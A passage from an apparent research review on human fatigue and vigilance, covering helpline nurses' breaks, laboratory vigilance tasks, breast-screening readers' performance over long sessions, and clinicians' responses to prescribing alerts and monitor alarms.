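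Flexible analysis is a smaller concern here than in many studies. Allan and colleagues corrected for having run four tests, and both results for breaks comfortably passed the stricter threshold. However, they took their data from a wider study of stress among nurses and do not describe a preregistered plan for this analysis. A different definition of a break, or a cut-off other than 12 hours, might have changed the result. Andersson and colleagues admit that their cut-offs were somewhat arbitrary, but they fixed them before they could see how the choice affected the results.

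The same change would also be harder to detect in the Swedish outcome than in the Scottish one. In Scotland, about 7 in 100 callers moved from a less urgent decision to a referral within 12 hours. If 7 in 100 Swedish callers moved up one level of urgency, the average rating would rise by 0.07 points, an effect size (d) of about 0.05. That is as large as the difference between the Swedish morning and afternoon nurses, for which the published Bayes factor was evidence of no effect.

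Around breaks, though, the upper end of the Swedish interval is a rise of only about 0.03 points, or 3 in 100 callers moving up one level. An effect as large as the Scottish one should have been visible if the Swedish nurses had worked as long without a rest as those in Scotland. They may have worked for less time, because the Swedish rules required only five calls before a break. Five calls usually take less than an hour, and some of those runs may have started soon after an earlier break. The test could therefore have missed fatigue that takes two hours to develop.

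An experiment could settle more of this than further records of ordinary shifts. Allan and colleagues suggest varying the length of breaks. If a helpline also set the timing of breaks at random, demand could no longer determine which nurses went without one. Independent clinicians could then listen to calls recorded before and after breaks and judge whether tired nurses were being more cautious or making more mistakes.

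## Detection of rare targets in long sessions: laboratory watches and mammogram reading

In detection studies, researchers know which cases contained a target, so they can tell whether people became worse at recognising targets or only less willing to report them. Court and helpline records, by contrast, show what people decided but rarely whether they were right. Psychologists have run detection studies in laboratories since the 1940s, and breast-screening records now show how specialists perform in their ordinary work.

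### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. N. H. Mackworth then gave the first laboratory demonstration of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement. His observers spent two hours watching a clock hand that moved in regular steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

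*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews findings by Mackworth and later researchers on the decline in detection during long watches. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Because a telephone call gives little rest, the recovery after one suggests that the observers had stopped paying attention rather than exhausted some capacity.

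### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

A fall in detections could mean that observers have lost sensitivity (d′), adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target, or both. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion changed, while another team, using a clock whose hand sometimes paused, found that sensitivity fell.

According to Klein and Feltmate, later reviewers also disagreed. In 1979, Parasuraman concluded that d′ fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, for example, to notice that a tone was slightly louder than usual. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that d′ fell in the vast majority of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description.

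Some of those falls in d′ may come from how researchers calculate it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that common vigilance tasks produce few false alarms, which makes d′ unreliable. An observer who makes no false alarms at the start cannot make fewer later. If the observer then adopts a stricter criterion and detects fewer targets, the calculated d′ falls even though the observer's ability has not changed.

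Another possibility is that observers sometimes stop paying attention altogether. During such a lapse they miss obvious and faint signals alike and make no false alarms. Suppose an observer normally reports 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 5% of other events. If the observer looks elsewhere for a fifth of the time late in the session, those rates would fall to 64% and 4% for that period.

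| | Attending throughout | Looking away a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signals reported | 80% | 64% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Criterion, c | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The observer appears to have lost sensitivity and become more cautious, though neither has changed while they are watching.

Researchers can separate the three causes by varying signal strength and plotting the share of signals people report at each strength. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people sometimes miss even the most obvious signals.

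*A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) compared psychometric curves for the first and last four minutes of an online watch. It found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only very weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reported a preregistered replication in which lapses and the criterion again accounted for most of the decline. These experiments show that a large part of the classic vigilance decrement can occur without a loss of sensitivity. They do not rule out a real loss in harder tasks, because they use simple displays and often come from the same group of researchers.

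### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

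Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the readers' daily work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session. The session also differed from normal work in that no patient's treatment depended on it, but that is unlikely to explain why readers found more cancers there.

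One explanation, the multiple-decision model, is that people who seldom find a target give up each search sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report one. Demanding stronger evidence reduces the total number of mistakes when targets are rare, but it is a poor policy if a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

The effect depends on how rare people expect targets to be, not on fatigue, so it can be present from the first case. But expectations can also change during a session. A reader who has seen 60 normal images in a row may expect the next to be normal too and search it more quickly. In a record of decisions, this looks the same as a decline caused by tiredness.

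The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only method that improved detection was inserting short runs of cases in which targets were common and telling people after each whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

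### A trial of reading order

In Britain's breast-screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms, and either can propose recalling her for further tests. Both usually read each batch of about 35 women in the same order. If readers become less vigilant as they work through a batch, both will be less attentive to the women at the end.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy for falling vigilance at 46 screening centres in England. For each batch of mammograms, software randomly assigned the second reader to work in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. If vigilance fell during a batch, the readers should have found more cancers when they worked in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

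Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% interval −0.02 to 0.04). The researchers had designed the trial to detect one additional cancer found per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which lies outside the interval.

This comparison alone does not prove that the readers performed equally well throughout a batch. The average reader wanted to recall 6.4% of women in first position but only 4.6% of those in 40th, yet reversing the order had no clear effect on how many women the programme recalled or how often the two readers disagreed. Since the comparison did not reveal this change, it could also have missed a change in cancer detection.

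Each reader's results by position in the batch provide more direct evidence. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first (1.3% lower, with an interval from 7% lower to 5% higher). However, a batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the decrement usually takes to develop in the laboratory.

### Up to 200 mammograms without a break

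Many of these readers did several batches in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the time of each decision to join the batches into longer sessions. A session ended when a reader entered no decision for at least 20 minutes. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and followed readers up to the 200th case, which took most of them more than two hours. The researchers also counted cancers found through symptoms in the three years after screening as missed. Some of these must have grown after the mammogram, so the count overstates the readers' errors.

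Readers wanted to recall 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no change in d′ or in the share of cancers detected, and concluded that accuracy improved because readers made fewer false alarms. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates is 28,400 women a year.

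In the trial's opposite-order batches, the women who came first for one reader came last for the other. Recall rates and reading times fell over the session in both orders, so differences between the women alone do not explain the falls. Fast readers choosing longer sessions do not explain them either, because the same falls appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length.

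Readers could still take a break when they felt tired, even after 60 cases, so the 200th case usually went to a reader who felt able to continue. The results are good evidence about specialists who control their own breaks, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a manager told them to keep going.

The evidence on detection is also less precise than one would expect from a sample of a million women, because fewer than 1 in 100 had a cancer to find. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases (interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The data are therefore compatible with no decline, but also with one large enough to matter to patients.

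If readers became stricter while d′ stayed the same, they would be expected to find somewhat fewer cancers. Over the first session of the day, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 95.3% to 96.5%. Under the standard signal-detection formulas, a reader who starts by finding 80% of cancers would then find about 76%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the actual drop is smaller because British readers recall women with only minimal signs of cancer, so a slightly stricter criterion mainly spares healthy women from recall. This is plausible because only about one in five of the women recalled in the trial had cancer.

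After a break, readers' recall rate moved back towards its earlier level. Readers who had been away for at least eight hours recalled about 5% of women at first and 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the rate started at 4.7% and fell to 3.2%. A short break therefore seems to reset the criterion only partly. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no sign that breaks restored a lost ability to find cancer, and they recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length readers choose.

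### The Norwegian records

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. They defined a break as 15 minutes without a decision, and concluded that the radiologists became slightly less able to find cancers during a session. The table compares their results with the British ones.

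| | Britain | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Cases compared | Start of session and 200th | 10th and 200th |
| Readiness to act | Recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24% | False alarms fell from 5.4% to 3.9% |
| Cancers detected | Estimated fall of 8% (interval −21% to +3%) | Fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings, or 10% |
| Authors' conclusion about detection | No change | Small decline |

The two studies estimate almost the same drop in detection and differ mainly in whether it is distinguishable from chance.

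Most of the Norwegian fall in detected cancers seems to have occurred because there were fewer known cancers late in the sessions, not because readers missed more. Between the 10th and 200th cases, detected cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000 readings, but recorded misses rose by only 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.69. If the whole fall had come from tired readers missing cancers that fresh readers would have caught, misses should have risen by as much as detections fell.

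Readers detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, compared with 3.8 after the 66th. One reason Backmann and colleagues give is that radiologists sometimes read a suspicious case early because a radiographer or first reader had told them about it. The researchers left the first three positions out of their main analysis, but some later cases may also have been moved forward for this reason.

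The Norwegian analysis could also have hidden a decline, because it recorded a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the same woman. Both radiologists normally read the mammograms in the order the women attended, so both could have been tired when they reached the same cancer, and a cancer they both missed would not count. The British records are better on this point because they include cancers found later through symptoms.

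### Why specialists may not show the laboratory decrement

The screening records show no clear sign of the steep early loss that Mackworth found, although readers in both countries became less ready to act. This could be because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished, so a reader whose attention lapses can look again. In Mackworth's task, an observer who looked away could miss the brief double jump of the clock hand. By 1971, Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view.

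Specialists can also slow down for a difficult case, and most care about finding cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled their own pace. The screeners' detection of simulated threats declined little at low or medium workloads, but it did decline when the workload was high. The study also found no difference in detection between screeners who worked for 20 minutes and those who could work for up to an hour and take a break when they chose.

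AuntMinnieEurope reports that a team led by Taylor-Phillips reanalysed six laboratory experiments with radiologists. In the four experiments that recorded time, readers spent 9% to 23% less time on each case as the session progressed. The share of abnormalities that readers found fell, or the share of normal cases they cleared rose, only in the three longest sets, which had 60 or 100 cases. The change was largest in the set of 100 chest CT scans, where each case contained many images and the researchers limited the time per case. Specialists are therefore not immune to the decrement, and may be less protected from it if they cannot set their own pace.

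### Later in the working day

Time of day differs from time since the last break because it can also reflect a different mix of patients or hours of other work. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied 97,671 screening examinations read by 18 radiologists in Rhode Island. The examinations were either ordinary mammograms or tomosynthesis, a newer method that produces hundreds of thin images of each breast.

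According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022), the odds of a recall rose by 11.5% with each hour of the day when radiologists with five years' experience or less read tomosynthesis images. At that pace, a recall rate of 9%, the average for these images, would reach about 13% after four hours. More experienced radiologists showed no rise with either kind of image.

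The society attributes the rise to fatigue, but time of day is only an indirect measure of it. The study included 18 radiologists, so the less experienced group was small and a few individuals could have affected the result. AuntMinnie's *Pandemic affected DBT recall, false-positive rates* describes further work by the same researchers, in which the hourly rise disappeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. They have linked this to lighter workloads, which would fit fatigue, but the mix of women screened may also have changed.

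Another difficulty is that the direction of the change differs between studies. Readers in Britain and Norway recalled fewer women as a session went on, while these radiologists recalled more as the day went on. As in the clinical studies, either result is easy to attribute to fatigue afterwards. Tired readers might recall fewer women because they search less, or more because they are unsure and recall is the safer choice.

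An experiment by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues is better evidence that the ability to detect abnormalities can decline over a working day. *Fatigue in radiology* reports that 20 radiologists and 20 trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before a day of clinical work and again after one. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, roughly the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal case more suspicious than a random normal one. Unlike the recall rate, this measure does not depend on how readily the reader calls a case abnormal. It fell from 0.885 to 0.852, a small but statistically significant loss. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that fracture detection declined more among the trainees, which resembles the difference by experience in Rhode Island.

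### Night shifts and sleep loss

A night shift combines long hours with lost sleep and work at a time when people normally sleep. Tarek Hanna and colleagues at Emory University compared day and night shifts of the same length. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* reports that 12 radiologists read 20 bone X-rays near the end of a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. They were less accurate after the night shift and took 36 seconds per case instead of 25. They also took longer to first look at the fracture, 14.9 seconds compared with 11.1.

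Both shifts lasted nine hours, so hours worked cannot explain the difference. Lost sleep or the time of night could, but the experiment cannot separate them. It was also small, with 12 participants, seven of them trainees. The slower reading contrasts with the mammogram readers, who became faster as their sessions went on. People who are short of sleep may be trying to search properly and finding it harder, whereas people late in a long session may be searching less.

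Night work does not always lead to more errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a study of emergency reports at one hospital, found that reports written at night needed correction slightly less often than those written by day, though the difference could have been due to chance. The night staff had fewer reports to write, about 20 an hour compared with 26 by day. The hospital also limited shifts to 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Either the lighter workload or the rest could have kept errors down, but the records do not show which.

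## Alert logs: how clinicians respond to decision-support warnings

Responding to a prescribing alert is more like reviewing an automated recommendation than reading a mammogram is, because the doctor judges a warning produced by software, while the mammogram readers looked for signs of cancer themselves. Electronic records log both the alert and the response, so researchers have millions of these judgements to study. Most researchers have counted how often clinicians dismiss alerts, and few have tested whether clinicians' responses get worse as alerts accumulate.

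### From trigger to dismissal

Decision-support software checks each drug order against a set of rules and displays an alert if the order matches one. Some rules list pairs of drugs that interact, and others concern the patient's recorded allergies, age or kidney function.

An interruptive alert, or pop-up, blocks the screen until the clinician responds. A non-interruptive alert appears beside the rest of the record, and the clinician can keep working without responding to it. Many pop-ups close with one click, but some require the clinician to give a reason, and a "hard stop" prevents the order from going through as written. The same systems produce reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that is due, usually when a clinician opens the patient's record.

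*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) reports how long clinicians at Duke University's hospitals and clinics kept 1.2 million pop-up alerts open. They closed 67% of hospital alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds, which is enough time to read about a dozen words at an ordinary speed. The researchers think many of the fastest closures were habitual, but a clinician who has seen an alert many times may also recognise it at a glance. Clinicians kept patient-safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other kinds, but safety alerts were also more likely to require typing or a change to the order.

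Few of these clinicians saw enough pop-ups to tire them within a shift. The median was 12 a month, and the busiest 5% averaged 169. Those counts leave out drug-interaction warnings. Other systems produce far more alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians in New York who typically received about 4,200 reminders and 970 drug alerts a year, or roughly four per patient visit.

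### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts, in which clinicians' override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings only and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The 2025 review has not yet been peer reviewed.

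Researchers usually assess whether overrides were appropriate by having pharmacists or doctors check the patient's record against published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with between 3% and over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate.

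Some of this variation must come from differences between hospitals and their software, but some probably comes from the criteria experts used to judge overrides. Experts within a study agreed closely, but each research team wrote its own rules for which overrides counted as appropriate, so two teams could reach very different figures for the same overrides.

O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that the reasons clinicians select when they override an alert reveal little about alert fatigue. Among the most common reasons are "will monitor" and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. A doctor may choose "will monitor" because they have planned a blood test, or because it is the quickest way to close the window.

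A large study of outpatient clinics around Boston shows that the override rate can mislead. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, 1,718 clinicians received more than 157,000 alerts and overrode 52% of them, but 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The table gives Poly and colleagues' figures from the same study for four kinds of alert. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate.

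| Kind of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts inappropriately overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but experts judged nearly all the allergy overrides appropriate and nearly all the kidney overrides inappropriate. A hospital that monitored only override rates would miss this difference.

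Inappropriate overrides do not always harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review examined adverse drug events, and the review lists an increase linked to inappropriate overrides for all five.

### Why most alerts can be false

Dangerous orders are rare, so even a fairly accurate rule will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 drug orders are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and correctly leaves 90% of the safe ones alone. Medical researchers call these two percentages the alert's sensitivity and specificity. (This sensitivity is a property of the software, unlike d′, which describes the reviewer.)

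| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or one in 12, concern a dangerous order. A doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right about 92% of the time, but will let all 90 dangerous orders through.

The share of true alerts depends heavily on specificity. If the software raised no alert for 99% of safe orders, it would produce only 99 false alerts, and 48% of all alerts would be true. If dangerous orders were one-tenth as common and the software performed no better than in the table, fewer than 1% of alerts would be true.

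A true alert can also be useless to the person who receives it. A specialist who prescribes the same pair of interacting drugs every week, and always orders the right blood tests, learns nothing from a warning that the drugs interact. The proportion of alerts worth a clinician's attention may therefore be even lower than calculated.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians' response rates may reflect probability matching, which means responding to a signal about as often as responding is worthwhile. If 8% of alerts were worthwhile, a clinician matching probabilities would act on about 8% and override 92%. That override rate is within the range Poly and colleagues found, and probability matching could produce it without fatigue. Probability matching is still a poor way to handle alerts, because a clinician who can't tell true alerts from false ones and acts on 8% of them at random catches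 only 8% of the dangers.

### Measuring fatigue as a decline

An override rate measured once cannot show a decline in how often clinicians accept alerts, because clinicians who override 90% of alerts may have done so since the software was installed. Ray and colleagues examined 22 reviews, of which only one said how it measured alert fatigue, and that review did not look for a decline.

Ray and colleagues also question whether fatigue explains the pattern in the Boston study. If clinicians were dismissing alerts indiscriminately, they should override every kind at a similar rate, but the rates ranged from 24% to 85%. The clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, stating the danger more clearly could work better than showing fewer alerts. This is evidence against completely automatic dismissal, but not against milder fatigue. A clinician with little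 patience left might first stop reading the kinds of alert that had been least useful.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. The measure is based on the assumption that alerts take time to produce overload, desensitisation or distrust. A larger fall would indicate more severe fatigue. They suggest validating the measure by testing whether such falls occur where alerts are more numerous and less relevant. It would not detect fatigue that builds up during a shift and disappears overnight.

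Fatigue can be hard to detect in alert logs without an early baseline. If a hospital starts measuring after its clinicians have received alerts for ten years, they may already have stopped paying attention, and the logs will show no further decline in their responses.

Another problem with the rate of appropriate responses is that it depends mostly on how clinicians handle false alerts, which can far outnumber true ones. Suppose clinicians receive 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 80 are true. If they ignored every alert, they would miss all 80 true ones, but 92% of their responses would still count as appropriate.

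| | Baseline month | Later month | Ignoring every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on (of 80) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| False alerts overridden (of 920) | 900 | 880 | 920 |
| Override rate | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Appropriate responses | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The number of true alerts that clinicians miss doubles from 20 to 40, while the override rate stays the same. The proposed measure reflects this decline, with appropriate responses falling from 96% to 92%, but clinicians who ignored every alert would also score 92%. Researchers should therefore report responses to true and false alerts separately, just as they have to read a reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate together.

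### Overload and desensitisation

Two explanations of alert fatigue lead to different remedies. One is overload, meaning that clinicians have too little time and attention to pick out the useful alerts, so fewer useless alerts would help. The other is desensitisation, or habituation, in which clinicians respond less strongly to an alert each time they see it. Changing the alert's appearance might help with this.

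Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians from 2010 to mid-2013. If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more repeated alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, they should respond well to a new reminder at first, then less often over time.

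Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patient visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference. With a 30% drop for each added reminder, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four and about 10% when there are five. The total accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.49, so the clinician would agree to provide less recommended care as reminders were added.

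That calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. The study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition. If a clinician dismisses a vaccination reminder and the patient remains unvaccinated, the reminder can appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which does not fit well with overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some other feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explains this result.

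The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, and just one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, possibly because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. The organisation had also used the same electronic record system since 2003, so its clinicians may have grown indifferent to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

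### Responses over weeks and months

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. They followed 178 doctors who received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first, and that the response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks. After 36 weeks it was still between 30% and 40%. (Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as 2.7% a week, but that would have left a final rate of about 19%.)

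The study covered 907 alerts, or about five per doctor. These alerts alone could hardly have overloaded anyone, although the doctors probably received other kinds too. They may have become used to the alert, or lost interest in the trial after concluding that few of their patients would qualify. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, Embi and Leonard also found that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses, so doctors who answered the alert became less likely to refer a patient.

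A larger study, *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to the measure that Ray and colleagues later proposed. It followed a single non-interruptive alert through 55,649 visits to 418 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. Doctors could add a diagnosis, open further guidance, or record that they had started treatment, referred the patient or had another reason not to act. These options covered most reasonable responses, so choosing none of them is better evidence of neglect than an ordinary override.

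Doctors initially used the depression alert in 50% to 60% of these visits. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts in these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and use of the depression alert then declined over many months. The researchers also counted the non-medication alerts each doctor had seen in the previous 90 days.

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Estimated chance that the doctor used the depression alert |
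|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| More than 720 | 20% |

Other alerts in the same visit made much less difference. The estimated chance was 35% with no competing alerts and 30% with three or more. Recent experience of alerts therefore seemed to matter more than how many the doctor faced at that moment. The result held when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between doctors, so it does not simply reflect some doctors being more diligent.

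Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians lose interest in a particular reminder as it gets older, while Murad and colleagues tested whether they lose interest in one alert after seeing many alerts of all kinds. The two findings seem to conflict, but both could be true, because clinicians could become indifferent to alerts in general without responding any worse to an old reminder than to a new one.

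Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the date or for how many patients each doctor had seen recently. Anything else that gradually reduced use of the depression alert after mid-2019 could be mistaken for an effect of accumulated alerts. A doctor who saw more alerts had probably also seen more patients, so the decline might partly reflect workload. Doctors could also have treated depression without clicking anything in the alert.

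The Duke researchers observed a faster change in the time clinicians spent on a new pop-up that asked them to explain a patient's uncontrolled blood pressure or give their planned response. The median time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds in the third, then stayed there. Practice could explain this as easily as declining attention, because people answer a familiar form faster. The same two explanations are possible when programmers approve an AI agent's requests more quickly after a few weeks.

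### Nurses' responses during a shift

None of those studies compared the beginning of a shift with the end, but Christopher Bonafide and colleagues did, using 551 hours of video of nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They studied alarms from bedside monitors, which sound when a child's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level goes outside set limits. These alarms do not recommend a decision, but nurses have to judge whether to interrupt what they are doing to respond.

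HealthDay reports that the researchers recorded 38 nurses caring for 100 patients while 11,745 alarms sounded. Nearly all were valid, meaning they reflected a real change in the patient's measurements. But fewer than 1% required action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US government agency.

The median response time grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. According to McKnight's, it was 6.1 minutes in the second hour and 14.1 minutes in the eighth. This large increase occurred over the hours when fatigue from a day's work should appear.

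Nurses responded much faster to the 50 critical alarms, reaching those patients in about a minute on average, so slower responses do not necessarily mean worse care. They were fastest for potentially fatal heart rhythms, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and also responded faster when a child's family was absent. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), a separate study, likewise found that nurses relied on clinical details and context to decide how to respond.

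Nurses may therefore have responded more slowly late in the shift because they had learned which children's alarms were unimportant. They may also have been tired or busier. With only 50 critical alarms in the whole study, the researchers could not tell whether responses to those also slowed. Bonafide's study is evidence that behaviour changes within a shift, but not that nurses became worse at recognising danger.

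### Fewer, clearer and better-directed alerts

When a hospital removes alerts that rarely help, the override rate can fall even if clinicians pay no more attention to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose the pharmacists originally received 1,000 alerts and overrode 930. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them. They would still benefit from 500 fewer interruptions.

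Some evidence suggests that showing clinicians fewer unimportant alerts improves their decisions. Ancker and colleagues describe a review of warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with many other drugs. Experts judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

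Almost a third of the drug alerts in the New York clinics were repeats for the same patient within a year. After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so suppressing these would have changed very few prescriptions. Suppressing repeated reminders would have changed more decisions, because clinicians accepted 12% of those that followed an override. Even a repeated drug alert can become important if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last one.

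Tiering means matching the form of an alert to the seriousness of the danger. A hospital might use a hard stop for a potentially fatal combination, an ordinary pop-up for a moderate risk and a line of text for a minor one. Murad and colleagues cite studies in which doctors complied more often with drug-interaction alerts graded as more serious. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians at a Boston hospital said they wanted interruptions in proportion to risk and would tolerate false alarms about serious matters. Tiering depends on correct grading, because a doctor may never notice the line of text if the software grades a dangerous interaction as minor.

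Hospitals can also tailor alerts to the clinician's role. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they dismissed alerts that did not fit their responsibilities or that appeared as soon as they opened a record for another purpose. In New York, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, perhaps because they had less training in pharmacology and found the alerts more informative. But both groups accepted fewer than 1% of the alerts, so the difference involves very few decisions. Sending a warning only to a pharmacist would spare the doctor an interruption, but it would remove one of the two people who might have caught the error.

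O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly try to make alerts more specific by using laboratory results and other patient information. Family doctors also want more specific alerts. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, by Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, reviewed nine studies in which these doctors valued alerts as a safeguard but complained about their number, accuracy and lack of context.

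Ray and colleagues warn that more specific alerts may miss more dangers. In the earlier example, the software flagged 90 of 100 dangerous orders and 990 safe ones. If stricter rules flagged only 80 dangerous orders and 198 safe ones, the total number of alerts would fall by about three-quarters, and the share of true alerts would rise from 8% to 29%. However, ten more dangerous orders would go through without a warning. If doctors acted on 60% of true alerts before the change, they stopped 54 dangerous orders. They would have to act on at least 68% of true alerts under the stricter rules to stop as many.

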